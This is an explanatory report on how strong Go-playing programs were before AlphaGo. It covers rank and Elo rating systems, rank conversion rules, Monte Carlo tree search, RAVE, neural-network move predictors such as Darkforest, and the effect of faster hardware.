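# The strength of Go programs before AlphaGo and how far they stood below human players

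## How the strength of a Go player is measured

Computer Go is the attempt to write programs that play Go, a board game that began in China more than 2,500 years ago. Albert Zobrist probably wrote the first such program in 1968, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, and it could just beat a beginner. In October 2015, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a certified professional, 5–0. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported this as the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap. This report covers how strong Go programs were before that match and how their strength is known.

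For decades, Go programs and human players were not measured on the same scale. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) cites a warning from David Fotland, who wrote the successful program The Many Faces of Go, that early programs seldom entered human tournaments, so they had no ratings and the data from those years are poor. The surviving evidence consists of games in which a person gave the program a head start, ranks that programs earned on internet servers, ratings from games between programs, and guesses by people who had played against the programs. These use different units, and most disagreements about how strong the programs had become depend partly on how one unit is converted into another.

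### The game, its ranks and its handicaps

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, which is 19×19 on the full board. Stones do not move once placed, but a player can capture and remove opposing stones by surrounding them. Whoever controls more territory at the end wins. Beginners often use a 9×9 board, and so did many programmers. A 9×9 game lasts some 40 to 50 moves, compared with 250 or more on the full board. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives compensating points called komi, which are 6.5 under Japanese rules and 7.5 under Chinese rules. The half point prevents a tie. In an even game, White receives normal komi and neither side gets any other help.

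Amateur ranks start at about 30 kyu for someone who has just learned the rules and count down to 1 kyu. The next rank is 1 dan, and the dan ranks count up to about 7, or to 9 on some servers. Professional organisations award a separate series of ranks, from 1p to 9p. These are much closer together than the amateur ranks, and 1p and 9p are generally no more than two or three handicap stones apart.

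In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and puts extra stones on the board before White's first move. Each stone is meant to offset about one amateur rank. People and programs played rated games on one scale on the internet server KGS, whose help page *Rating System* gives the example of a 2 dan playing a 3 kyu. They are four ranks apart, so four stones should make a good game. The number of stones at which a program starts to beat a professional therefore gives a rough measure of the gap between them, whereas twenty straight losses in even games would show only that the professional is stronger.

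A handicap stone is worth about one rank only on the full 19×19 board. On 9×9 it is worth roughly six, because White has so few moves to catch up. An even result against a professional on 9×9 is therefore weak evidence of a program's rank on 19×19.

### Ratings and win rates

Ranks express strength in stones, while the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, expresses it in chances of winning. Each player has a number, and if D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, then

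expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

In a game without draws, the expected score is the probability of winning. A player rated 100 points above the opponent has a probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, and a player rated 230 points above has 1/(1 + 10^(−0.575)), or 79%. Only the difference in ratings matters, so a 100-point lead means 64% for both beginners and champions. According to notes from the University at Buffalo, a player's rating changes after each game by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected scores. A player expected to score 64% gains 0.36 of that constant by winning and loses 0.64 of it by losing.

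The formula is somewhat less reliable when two players are compared through a long chain of opponents. Suppose A beats B in 80% of games and B beats C in 80%. The odds are 4 to 1 in each pairing, and the formula multiplies them to 16 to 1, which gives A a 94.1% chance against C. Labelle (2016) points out in *Elo Win Probability Calculator* that a normal curve, apparently Elo's own first choice, gives 95.4% from the same two facts. The difference is small here, but it matters more when a weak program and a strong one have been compared mainly through other opponents.

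### How KGS computes a rank

KGS matters more than any other server for this history because its ranks came from games against people. KGS's *Rating System Math* starts from the assumption that in an even game

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(RankB − RankA))),

where k fixes how much one rank is worth. This is the Elo formula with ranks in place of points. Setting the two expressions equal for players one rank apart gives 400k/ln 10, or about 174k, Elo points per rank. For a handicap game the server lowers White's rank by one for every stone, and it makes a further adjustment if the komi is unusual.

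The server then estimates a player's rank from the results of their games. For each possible rank, it calculates the probability of each result and multiplies these probabilities together. It gives the player the rank with the largest product. Because the opponents' ranks are estimated in the same way, the server keeps repeating the calculation for everyone and never arrives at a final list.

Suppose a newcomer has beaten a 9 kyu and lost to a 1 kyu. KGS would assign 5 kyu, halfway between, and add a question mark, because the true rank could easily be anything from 8 kyu to 2 kyu. With k at 0.85, a 5 kyu would produce that pair of results with a probability of 94%, and a 2 kyu or an 8 kyu with a probability of 70%. The curve of this probability against rank therefore has a very flat peak. KGS bases its confidence in a rank on how sharply the curve bends at the peak, and gives less weight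 to games against opponents whose own ranks are doubtful. It usually removes the question mark after two or three wins and as many losses in close games.

KGS counts only ranked games played on the full board in the last 180 days with a handicap of six stones or fewer, and weights each game by its age. A program that needed nine stones against its opponents therefore could not earn a rank from those games, and if a program suddenly improved, its older results could still affect its rank for up to half a year. The European Go Federation's ratings exclude games of less than 30 minutes because their results are less consistent, according to the European Go Database's *EGF Official ratings system*. KGS lists no such minimum, so a KGS rank can be based on very fast games.

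### Why a stone is worth more to stronger players

One stone is worth a different number of Elo points at different levels of play, so ratings cannot all be converted into ranks by dividing by a fixed number. Silver and colleagues equated 230 points with roughly one amateur dan rank on KGS. This agrees with the server's own method for dan players, but not for all weaker players.

In the European rating system, a one-grade advantage gives a player a better chance of winning at higher grades. Ratings rise by 100 points a grade, with 1 kyu at 2000, 1 dan at 2100 and 6 dan at 2600. They look like Elo ratings but are not. Under the formula in use since 2021, the odds in favour of a player rated r1 against one rated r2 are ((3300 − r2)/(3300 − r1))^7. A 1 dan playing a 1 kyu has odds of (1300/1200)^7, or 1.75 to 1, a 64% chance of winning. A 7 dan playing a 6 dan has odds of (700/600)^7, or 2.94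 to 1, a 75% chance. The European Go Database describes an older method, used throughout the period before AlphaGo, which gives higher chances that also rise with grade.

The table below gives the stronger player's chance of winning an even game against someone one grade lower, with the matching Elo gap in brackets. The European rows follow from the two published formulas, and the KGS and American rows come from figures that Labelle collected.

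| Rating method | 19 kyu v. 20 kyu | 1 dan v. 1 kyu | 7 dan v. 6 dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| European, before 2021 | 62% (87) | 72% (165) | 79% (232) |
| European, since 2021 | 56% (39) | 64% (97) | 75% (187) |
| KGS | 70% (148) | between 70% and 79% | 79% (226) |
| American | 83% (270) | 83% (270) | 83% (270) |

A handicap stone affects the result more between stronger players because, according to the European database, they play more consistently. The stone is worth about 14 points, roughly twice komi, at any level. Beginners can lose several times that in one misjudged fight and win it back in the next, so a 14-point lead often makes no difference to the result. Professionals make only small errors against each other, so that lead is very hard to recover.

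Labelle uses komi to extend the estimate to professional level. In professional games, a one-point change in komi shifts Black's winning percentage by 3.1 points, which corresponds to about 21.6 Elo. Counting a stone as fourteen points makes it worth 302 Elo. Labelle fairly calls this a "bold extrapolation", since it applies a measurement of one point to a whole stone. Still, the limiting case supports the idea that a stone is worth more Elo at higher levels of play. Nobody would ever beat a perfect player who starts with any real advantage, so the Elo value of a stone would have no upper bound.

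The steepness of the curve remains unsettled. Labelle thinks the constant American value is clearly too high for weak players and the older European curve too flat, and adds that observed win rates understate the true slope. Ratings contain errors, so some players rated one grade apart are closer in strength than that, or the lower-rated player is actually the stronger one, and their games pull the average win rate towards 50%. This matters for the history of Go programs because applying a dan-level rate to kyu-level players understates how many ranks a program improved. A program that gained 690 Elo points improved by three ranks at 230 points a rank, but by nearly five at the 148 points that KGS implies for players of 5 kyu and below.

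### Differences between national and server scales

A rank also depends on who issued it. KGS keeps its scale stable using anchors, who are regular players with stable results and fixed reference ranks assigned by the server. After computing everyone's rank, the server shifts the whole list up or down until the anchors' average computed rank equals their average assigned rank. The anchors' names are secret because, according to KGS's *Anchors*, anchors who knew their status played fewer rated games and chose days when they were playing their best. Changes to the group of anchors slightly shift everyone's rank, which the KGS help pages give as one reason a rank can move while its owner is not playing. These shifts preserve the differences between players, but the absolute level is a local convention, and KGS states that its ranks are not supposed to equal European, American or any other ranks.

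The British Go Association puts the KGS scale slightly below the European in strength, close to the American, and rather above the Japanese, so a KGS 5 dan would be slightly weaker than a European 5 dan and clearly stronger than a Japanese 5 dan. Individual experience varied more than this suggests. In *KGS vs. EGF rank*, a post on a Go forum, Ares89 describes a country where players above 1 dan on KGS entered tournaments two or three ranks lower to match European ranks, while kyu players did not adjust theirs. This is one anecdote, but some disputes about how strong the programs were involved differences no larger than two ranks.

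Even within one system, a player's rating may not match the nominal value for their rank. The record of matches on computer-go.info lists Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German champion who played two of the leading programs, as 6 dan with a European rating of 2547 in 2015, half a grade below the nominal 2600. It lists Fan Hui, a professional 2 dan, at 2759, above the nominal 2730. European points also differ from Elo points. With the 212-point gap between the two players, the Elo formula would give Fan Hui a 77% chance of beating Dickhut, while the European formula of the time gave about 94%.

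### Wedd's conversion rules

Nick Wedd kept that record of matches, and to plot its results on one graph had to turn every opponent and every handicap into a single number. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* sets out the rules:

- One stone has the same meaning at all playing strengths.
- One amateur grade equals one stone.
- One professional grade equals a third of a stone.
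- A professional 1 dan equals an amateur 6⅓ dan, which puts a 9p at amateur 9 dan.
- A handicap of n stones is worth n − ½ stones.

Wedd presents all five as assumptions, but some are less doubtful than others. One grade equals one stone almost by definition, and the European federation counts handicap games in its ratings partly to keep this true. The half stone follows from how handicaps work. In an even game, Black moves first and gives White komi in return. With n handicap stones, Black gets n − 1 extra moves and also the first move without giving komi, which is worth half a stone. The handicap is therefore worth n − ½ stones, and European ratings also subtract this half stone. When a 2 dan gives a 3 kyu four stones, one for each grade between them, White is still half a stone better off.

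Conversions from professional to amateur ranks are less well supported. The European scale sets 1p equal to 7 dan and spaces the professional grades 30 points apart, which puts a 9p at 9.4 dan, but the database lists these values as provisional. If a program wins half its games against a 9p while taking four stones, it is 5½ dan by Wedd's rules (9 − 3½) and 5.9 dan by the European values. If the opponent is a 1p, the two results are 2⅚ and 3½ dan. The choice of table therefore changes the program's rank by 0.4 in the first case and by two thirds in the second. The estimate is also uncertain because the professional may not have been playing at full strength.

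The rules are least reliable for large handicaps. KGS acknowledges that the effect of more than a few stones is probably not linear, yet the early record consists largely of games with large handicaps. At the end of 1997, three Taiwanese inseis, or trainee professionals, each gave 11 stones to HandTalk, then the leading program. HandTalk won two of the games and lost one. Wedd counts an insei as an amateur 6 dan, and a 6 dan giving 11 stones as equivalent to a 6 kyu playing without a handicap. The half-stone rule, strictly applied, would make it 5½ kyu. The graph marks it as slightly improbable that HandTalk was 7 kyu or weaker, because of the two wins, and slightly improbable that it was 5 kyu or stronger, because of the loss.

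It takes many games to narrow the range of possible ranks, because at kyu level a player one stone too weak for the handicap still wins about three games in ten. Wedd also treated opponents' ranks as equivalent regardless of which national association or server issued them, except for an adjustment to Korean ranks, though he noted that the systems "differ considerably". A position on the graph is therefore accurate to within a rank or two at best.

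### Strong amateur level and professional level

Writers on computer Go freely use phrases such as "strong amateur play." Silver and colleagues use it to describe earlier programs, including Pachi. That open-source program was ranked 2 dan on the KGS Go server, a level that thousands of club players match.

From here on, "strong amateur level" means holding a rank of about 5 dan or above against human opponents on the full board. A player holds a rank by keeping it over many games, or by a comparable run of results against people of known rank, so one win over a 6 dan is not enough. A 5 dan is between 1⅓ and 2 stones weaker than a new professional, according to the conversions above. Inseis, at around amateur 6 dan, are at this level.

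Professional level means winning even games against certified professionals on the full 19×19 board. A win with four handicap stones does not meet that standard, however strong the opponent, and neither does a win on a 9×9 board.

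## Search methods and games between programs, 1968 to 2015

### Hand-coded programs

To choose a move, Zobrist's 1968 program estimated who was ahead using an influence function, which gives each empty point a number that rises with black stones nearby and falls with white ones. These numbers roughly map each side's territory. According to the British Go Association, the program also introduced Zobrist hashing, which turns a board position into a single number so that repeated positions are easy to spot. Go programs need to detect repeated positions because the ko rule forbids recapturing a stone at once if that would restore the previous position.

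The programs of the 1970s were hardly stronger. Jon Ryder's 1971 program lost to a novice. Jon Diamond's program, from London University, played at about 20 to 25 kyu. In 1973 it played a Cambridge program by Jack Davies in the first match between two programs, which was never finished. Walter Reitman and Bruce Wilcox began Interim.2 in 1972 and reported in 1978 that it had beaten a 22 kyu player. Interim.2 looked ahead only along moves that served a particular goal, not over the whole board.

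Tournaments for programs started in 1984, when Wilcox's Nemesis won the first of a series sponsored by the Unix user group Usenix. The main event soon became the contest run by Taiwan's Ing Foundation, in which about 16 programs played five to seven rounds each November. Smart Games, the website of Many Faces of Go's author David Fotland, lists the placings. Mark Boon's Goliath won in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Chen Zhixing's HandTalk won in 1993 and then won seven events in a row, counting both the Ing contests and the FOST Cups in Japan, from 1995 to the FOST Cup of 1998. It won the last of these because the organisers disqualified the top two finishers for plagiarising HandTalk. At the Ing contest later that year, Many Faces of Go won and HandTalk came fourth. With so few rounds, a single placing is weak evidence of a program's strength. Many Faces of Go had come tenth in one event of 1997 and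 fourth in the other.

These programs relied on Go knowledge that people had entered by hand. *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011) describes databases of many thousands of patterns, which expert players sometimes spent years building. They covered openings, standard corner sequences and tactical tricks, and a pattern that matched the position suggested a move. Many Faces of Go then ran small searches to decide which groups of stones would live or die, and used the results to evaluate the whole board. GNU Go, an open-source program first published in 1989, had separate routines for capturing stones, connecting them and forming eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group safe from capture. It estimated how much each legal move would help with all of these goals.

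GNU Go became the usual benchmark for later programs because it was free and stable. By 2006, hand-coded programs were improving more slowly, and faster processors made them only slightly stronger.

### Why alpha-beta search failed

Chess programs had beaten the world champion with a different method, minimax search. They looked many moves ahead through a tree of possible continuations, scored each position where they stopped, and worked backwards, assuming each side would choose its best move. Alpha-beta pruning makes this search faster without changing the answer. For example, if Black has found that move A guarantees a score of at least +3, and the first White reply to move B lowers the score to −2, Black can reject B without looking at White's other replies.

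Silver and colleagues estimate that Go has about 250 legal moves per position, against 35 in chess. Looking four moves ahead means searching 250⁴, or 3.9 billion, positions in Go and 35⁴, or 1.5 million, in chess. Alpha-beta pruning can at best reduce these counts to about twice their square roots, or roughly 125,000 and 2,450.

A computer can search 125,000 positions, but it also has to judge who is ahead at the end of each line of play, and this was as much of a problem for Go programs as the number of possible moves. Adding up the pieces gives a usable first estimate in chess, but counting stones is almost useless in Go, because a player with less territory may have the stronger position, and the effect of a move may not show for another 50 or 100 moves. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the principles of Go were "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess". *The Grand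 Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) still rated the best known evaluation functions at beginner level. Searching deeper doesn't help much when the evaluations are bad. Good evaluations were also slow to compute, since Many Faces of Go had to run its life-and-death searches before it could assess a single position.

### Judging a position by random games

Monte Carlo programs did not use an evaluation function. Such a program plays the game from a given position to the end, with largely random moves for both sides, and records the winner, which is easy to determine once the game is over. It repeats this thousands of times. If Black wins 60% of these playouts after one move and 45% after another, the first move looks better.

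Random playouts help evaluate Go positions even though the game involves no chance. Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues explain that a fixed rule for choosing moves might be right in 90% of positions, but it would always produce the same game from any given position, with the same mistakes. Random playouts cover many possible games, so individual mistakes tend to average out. This helps distinguish positions where most continuations win from those where winning depends on one precise sequence.

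The first Monte Carlo Go program, Gobble, appeared in 1993 and played at about 25 kyu. Bruno Bouzy and Bernard Helmstetter later made the method competitive. Their playouts used one piece of Go knowledge, a ban on filling one's own eyes, without which the games might never end. Bouzy's program Indigo, which also used patterns, won bronze on the full board in 2004 and 2006 at the Computer Olympiad, a tournament for game-playing programs.

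Plain averaging can badly overrate a move. Suppose Black makes a threat that White can answer in only one way, and there are 50 other legal replies. In random playouts White nearly always misses the answer, so the threat looks excellent, even though a competent opponent would refute it at once. More playouts don't fix this, because they only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading average.

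### Monte Carlo tree search

The solution was to use the results of earlier playouts to guide later ones, as Rémi Coulom did in the program Crazy Stone. Coulom's 2006 paper *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* describes a search in which a position's value shifts from the average of its playouts towards the minimax value as playouts accumulate. The same year, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published UCT, a simpler rule for guiding the search. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grew out of these two papers.

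The search keeps a tree of positions with the current one at its root. For each move in the tree it records how many playouts have passed through that move and how many of them Black won. It then repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program follows the most promising recorded move for whichever side is to play, until it leaves the tree.
2. **Expansion.** It adds the first new position it reaches to the tree.
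3. **Playout.** It plays from there to the end of the game with fast, partly random moves.
4. **Backup.** It adds the result to the record of every move it followed inside the tree.

When time is up, the program plays the move with the best average or, in some versions, the one with the most playouts. In the example of the threat, White's one good answer soon has a better record than the other 50. The program then selects it more and more often, which lowers the average for Black's threat. The tree grows deep along the important lines and stays shallow elsewhere, without anyone having to specify those lines in advance.

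Selection has a difficulty of its own. If the program always followed the best record so far, a good move that happened to lose its first playout might never get a second. UCT borrows its answer from the problem of a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts, who has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best and those that remain little tried. It gives each move the score

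w/n + c·√(ln N / n),

where n is the number of playouts through the move, w the number that the side to play won, N the total for the position and c a constant. The first term is the move's average result, and the second is a bonus for moves the program has seldom tried. Here is a position with 100 playouts divided among three moves, and c set to 1.

| Move | Playouts (n) | Wins (w) | Average | Bonus | Score |
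|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program tries C next, although C has the worst record, because ten playouts are too few to rule it out. If C then loses four playouts in a row, its score falls to 0.86 and the program switches to B. If c were 0.2, the bonus would be a fifth as large and the program would stay with A.

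Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the values at the root converge on those of perfect play as the number of playouts grows. No earlier method that worked in Go had this guarantee, but it is of little practical use because the number of playouts needed may be astronomically large. In practice, a program's strength depended on how good its estimates were after a few thousand playouts.

### MoGo, RAVE and learned patterns

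Sylvain Gelly, Yizao Wang and colleagues in France brought UCT to Go in the program MoGo, and most of its early progress came from better playouts. After each move in a playout, MoGo first tried to save any of the player's stones in immediate danger of capture. Failing that, it looked for a few simple 3×3 patterns next to the last move, then for a capture anywhere, and only then played at random. The patterns only had to produce plausible local sequences, so they were far simpler than those of the hand-coded programs. Gelly, Wang and colleagues report in *MoGo* that, against GNU Go with 70,000 playouts a move, uniformly random playouts won 46.9% of games, the August 2006 version won 65%, and the November version won 81%.

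The next gain came from rapid action value estimation (RAVE). Basic MCTS evaluates each move in each position separately, which is slow when there are hundreds of moves. In Go, a good point is often still good a few moves later, so RAVE evaluates a move using every playout in which the player made it at any later time. In an example from Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, Black played a certain move immediately in only one playout and lost, so the ordinary estimate is 0/1. Black played the same move at some point in nine playouts and won seven of them, so the RAVE estimate is 7/9.

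The RAVE estimate is available quickly but can be badly wrong, especially in a local fight, where one nearby stone may make a move pointless or vital. MoGo therefore mixed the two estimates and gave RAVE a weight of √(k/(3N + k)), where N is the number of playouts from the position. With k at 1,000, the weight is 1 at the start, one half after 1,000 playouts and 0.18 after 10,000. In tests, MoGo did best with k at 1,000 or more, so the RAVE estimate was more reliable until the search had run thousands of playouts. With RAVE in place, the best value for the UCT constant c was zero. RAVE already kept updating the moves that the program had not chosen, so the exploration bonus no longer helped overall.

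In *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT* (2007), Gelly and Silver measured these additions one at a time in 9×9 games against GNU Go, with 3,000 playouts a move. The last row adds starting values for new positions, which a separate program had learned by playing against itself. The Elo column is calculated from the win rates with the standard formula.

| Version of MoGo | Games won | Elo relative to GNU Go |
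|---|---|---|
| UCT with random playouts | 2% | −691 |
| with pattern-based playouts | 24% | −201 |
| with RAVE as well | 60% | +74 |
| with learned starting values as well | 69% | +139 |

The patterns added about 490 points, RAVE 275 and the starting values 65. These figures depend on the order in which the features were added, since each one could correct only the faults the previous ones had left.

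In the same experiments, the self-taught program was also used to choose the moves inside the playouts. Playing on its own, it beat MoGo's simple patterns in more than 90% of games. Surprisingly, when it supplied the playouts, the full search won only 9% of games against a weak setting of GNU Go, hardly more than with random moves, while MoGo's patterns won 49%. Strong playouts can still consistently favour one side, and the search depends on their average result being accurate. The later program Erica applied this idea, with some 2,000 playout parameters tuned to bring the average result close to a deep search's evaluation.

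Coulom took the patterns from human games. A second version of Crazy Stone treated each move a strong player chose as the winner of a contest against all the alternatives, and calculated an Elo rating for every pattern from the results. Small patterns guided the playouts, and a set of 17,000 larger ones decided which moves entered the tree first. Crazy Stone correctly predicted an expert's next move about 35% of the time.

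### When the gains came

CGOS, the server on which only programs play, gives the most continuous record. It fixes GNU Go at 1800 and rates everyone else relative to it. Gelly and Silver's survey of 2011 gives approximate ratings on the 9×9 board:

| Year | Program | Method | CGOS rating, 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Indigo | patterns and plain Monte Carlo | 1400 |
| 2006 | GNU Go, Many Faces of Go | patterns and alpha-beta | 1800 |
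| 2006 | NeuroGo | small neural network | 1850 |
| 2007 | RLGO | learning during the game | 2100 |
| 2007 | MoGo, Crazy Stone | MCTS | 2500 |
| 2009 | Fuego | MCTS | 2700 |
| 2010 | Many Faces of Go, Zen | MCTS | 2700 |

The first MCTS programs therefore gained about 700 points over the hand-coded ones within a year or so, enough to win 98% of games, but programs gained only another 200 in the next three years. Many Faces of Go appears twice, before and after Fotland put its tactical knowledge inside an MCTS framework. The change gained 900 points, which suggests that the old knowledge was already useful but needed a search that could use it.

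In *CGOS max rating graph* (2020), Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the program Aya, plotted the highest ratings on the server over time, including those for the full board. He saw slow progress from the arrival of Monte Carlo methods in 2006 up to 2012, then a big jump on 19×19 in 2016 with deep learning. The 9×9 ratings were much harder to raise. CGOS was not running from 2012 to 2015, so the jump spans at least three years without measurements, and CGOS data alone cannot show how much of it came at once. The full-board time limit had also dropped from 20 minutes to 15.

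Computer Olympiad results place the change of method at about the same time. HandTalk's successor Goemate won the first full-board event in 2000. Crazy Stone won gold on 9×9 in 2006, the year Coulom's paper appeared, and MoGo won gold on the full board in 2007. The rebuilt Many Faces of Go won on both board sizes in 2008, and Erica won the full-board event in 2010. Zen won on every board size from 2011 to 2015, but its closest rival, Crazy Stone, did not enter in those years, so these wins do not prove that Zen was the strongest program throughout.

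### Networks that predict expert moves

Neural networks had been tried in Go since at least 1994, with modest results. A 1994 network that learned to predict territory beat Wally, a very simple hand-coded program. NeuroGo won the 9×9 silver medal at the 2003 Olympiad but reached only about 13 kyu on the full board. Networks that predicted expert moves played worse. One from 2003 picked the professional's move 25% of the time and lost consistently to GNU Go. By 2013 the best predictor, which was not a neural network, reached 41%, but its developers still did not consider it a strong player by itself.

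In December 2014, two groups working independently changed this by using deep convolutional networks, which had recently transformed image recognition. Such a network applies the same small detectors at every point of the board and passes the results through many layers, so that later layers can respond to larger and more abstract arrangements of stones. The network outputs a probability for each possible move, and the program plays the move with the highest probability without reading ahead.

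Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained an eight-layer network for four days on a single graphics card. It predicted 41% of moves in a collection of professional games and 44% in games by strong players on KGS. It won 85% to 91% of its games against GNU Go, depending on the rules and the training data, and 12% to 14% against Fuego, an MCTS program with ten seconds a move. Clark and Storkey withheld the previous moves from the network because a network that relies on them may go wrong when its opponent's last move was a bad one. This removed a strong hint about an expert's next move; an earlier network's accuracy had dropped from 35% to 22% without it.

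Clark and Storkey estimated their network's strength at about 4 to 5 kyu, based on estimates of 6 to 8 kyu for GNU Go and 2 to 3 kyu for Fuego at those settings. Converting the win rate to ranks supports this. A win rate of 86% corresponds to 315 Elo points, or about two ranks at the 148 points per rank implied by KGS ratings for weaker players. Two ranks above GNU Go is 4 to 6 kyu, and two ranks below Fuego is 4 to 5 kyu.

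*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) describes a deeper network, with 12 layers, trained on 27 million positions from KGS. It predicted 55% of moves. Aja Huang, a team member and 6 dan amateur, predicted 52% of a random sample, with an error of about six percentage points either way. The database held more games by low dan players than by high ones, so the team gave the network the rank of the player to move as an input. During play they set this input to 9 dan, which made the program stronger than setting it to 1 dan.

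Accuracy and playing strength rose together as the team enlarged the network. A small three-layer version predicted 37.5% of moves and won 3% of its games against GNU Go. A larger three-layer version predicted 48% and won 62%, and the full network predicted 55% and won 97%. Accuracy was a less reliable guide to strength when comparing networks from different teams. Clark and Storkey's network, with 44% accuracy, did better against GNU Go than the three-layer network with 48%, which fits their suspicion that some accuracy comes from hints that don't help in play.

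Maddison and colleagues' network, playing without search, was about even with the MCTS program Pachi when Pachi ran 10,000 playouts a move, but won only 11% of games when Pachi ran 100,000. The network was hard to combine with MCTS because it took 0.15 seconds to evaluate a batch of 128 positions, while the search ran 47,000 playouts a second. The search therefore continued while the network ran, and used its evaluations once they were ready. With 100,000 playouts a move, the combined program beat the network alone in 87% of games.

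### Darkforest

Facebook's program Darkforest, described in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015), took the same approach further. Its network also had 12 layers, but they were at least twice as wide, and the later versions were trained to predict the next three moves instead of one. This was meant to push the network towards a plan, and also gave it more to learn from in each position. Training took about two weeks on four graphics cards. Accuracy on the next move rose by only two points, to 57%, but results in games improved much more. The table gives percentages of games won without search, and the numbers after Pachi and Fuego are their playouts per move.

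| Network | GNU Go | Pachi 10,000 | Pachi 100,000 | Fuego 10,000 | Fuego 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maddison and colleagues | 97 | 47 | 11 | 23 | 13 |
| darkforest (predicts one move) | 98 | 72 | 27 | 85 | 57 |
| darkfores1 (three moves) | 100 | 89 | 59 | 93 | 78 |
| darkfores2 (three moves, tuned) | 100 | 94 | 73 | 99 | 90 |

Tian and Zhu also let the networks play people on KGS without search. They were popular opponents and played about a hundred games a day. The first version settled between 1 kyu and 1 dan, the second at a strong 2 dan and the third at 3 dan, so a program that never looked ahead was stronger than most club players. It played well across the whole board but sometimes lost large groups to elementary tactics. It repeatedly misplayed ladders, which are chases across the board in which each move is forced. Good players rarely play ladders out because they can see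 the outcome, so the network had few to learn from. Tian and Zhu added a small separate search to handle them.

The full program, darkfmcts3, combined the best network with MCTS. Unlike Maddison and colleagues' search, it waited for the network's move predictions at every new position, and for most of the game it considered only the top three moves. Each playout therefore took more computation but explored more promising moves. With 5,000 playouts it won all 250 games against Pachi with 10,000. On KGS it used 75,000 playouts and 44 graphics cards, took 13 seconds a move and held a stable 5 dan rank, level with Zen and Crazy Stone and at the threshold of strong amateur level. The search never considered a move outside the network's top few, even if it was the only one that would save a group.

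Darkforest came third in the KGS tournament of January 2016, behind Zen and a Korean program, DolBaram, after a fault in its time management made it lose a won game to Zen. It also came second in the ninth UEC Cup, an annual tournament in Tokyo, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). At the beginning of 2016, Darkforest, which was built around a neural network and was less than a year old, was competing with the best conventional MCTS programs but had not overtaken them. DeepMind's AlphaGo, still unpublished, was already much stronger than all of them.

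### From results between programs to human ranks

Games between programs show how often one program beats another, but not how either ranks on the human scale. Elo ratings are only relative, and GNU Go's rating of 1800 on CGOS is a convention. Assigning a human rank requires knowing how at least one of the programs performs against people.

Win rates between programs can be converted to human ranks well if the program linking them is suitable. Pachi held 2 dan on KGS, and Silver and colleagues tested it at 100,000 playouts a move. Against Pachi at that setting, the three Darkforest networks won 27%, 59% and 73% of their games, which corresponds to −170, +63 and +169 Elo points. At about 200 points a rank, that puts them at roughly 1 dan, 2 dan and 3 dan, almost exactly the ranks where they settled against people. GNU Go is a worse link because it was much weaker than the networks. The first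 network won 98% of its games against GNU Go, which corresponds to a lead of 676 points, or four and a half ranks at the kyu-level rate. That would put the network somewhere between 1 and 3 kyu, a rank or two too low. The third network won every game against GNU Go, so its rating can't be calculated from that result.

Games between related programs need more caution. A new version usually shares most of its parent's weaknesses, so the results depend on what the programmers have just changed, and the gain can shrink against an unrelated program. When Tian and Zhu gave their first network a search of 1,000 playouts over its top five moves, it beat the bare network in 89.6% of games, a gain of 374 points. Against Pachi, the same addition raised its win rate from 71.5% to 88.4%, a gain of only 193 points, even though Pachi was no longer allowed to think during its opponent's turn. The gain did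 not shrink for their strongest network, which gained 134 points against its bare version and 156 against Pachi.

Measured gains can also differ between unrelated opponents. The best Darkforest network is about 530 Elo points stronger than Maddison and colleagues' network when measured against Pachi with 100,000 playouts, and about 710 points stronger when measured against Fuego. Part of the difference may be because the two teams used different releases of both opponents. But using a single Elo number means assuming that a program's strength is the same against every opponent, and a gap of 180 points, close to a full rank, is a reason to be cautious about a gain measured against only one.

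## What faster hardware added

Better software and faster computers both made Go programs stronger. To separate the two effects, programmers doubled the playouts, thinking time or processors of a single version of a program and measured how many more games it won.

### Why speed mattered little before 2006

Processor power doubled about every two years, but according to computer-go.info this had little effect on Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. Chess programs used the extra power to search deeper. Even with the best possible alpha-beta pruning, each extra move of depth multiplies the work by about 6 in chess and 16 in Go. With power doubling every two years, a chess program could search one move deeper after about five years, and a Go program after eight. Faster hardware also didn't improve a Go program's evaluation function or the moves in its pattern databases.

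MCTS programs can always use extra time to run more playouts. The random error in a win rate near 50% is about five percentage points after 100 playouts and half a point after 10,000. A faster computer can therefore separate moves that looked equal on a slower one, and search further ahead. Many processors can run playouts at the same time. By early 2016, according to computer-go.info, programs were using graphics cards, and an individual could rent a thousand processors for two hours.

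### Doubling the playouts

In 2008 the programmer Don Dailey tested how MoGo and a much weaker program, FatMan, improved with more playouts on the 9×9 board. Each level doubled the number of playouts per move. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that the programs were about equally strong at their lowest levels, where MoGo used 64 playouts and FatMan used 1,024. MoGo's better software was therefore equivalent to four doublings in playouts at that level, ignoring differences in how long each playout took.

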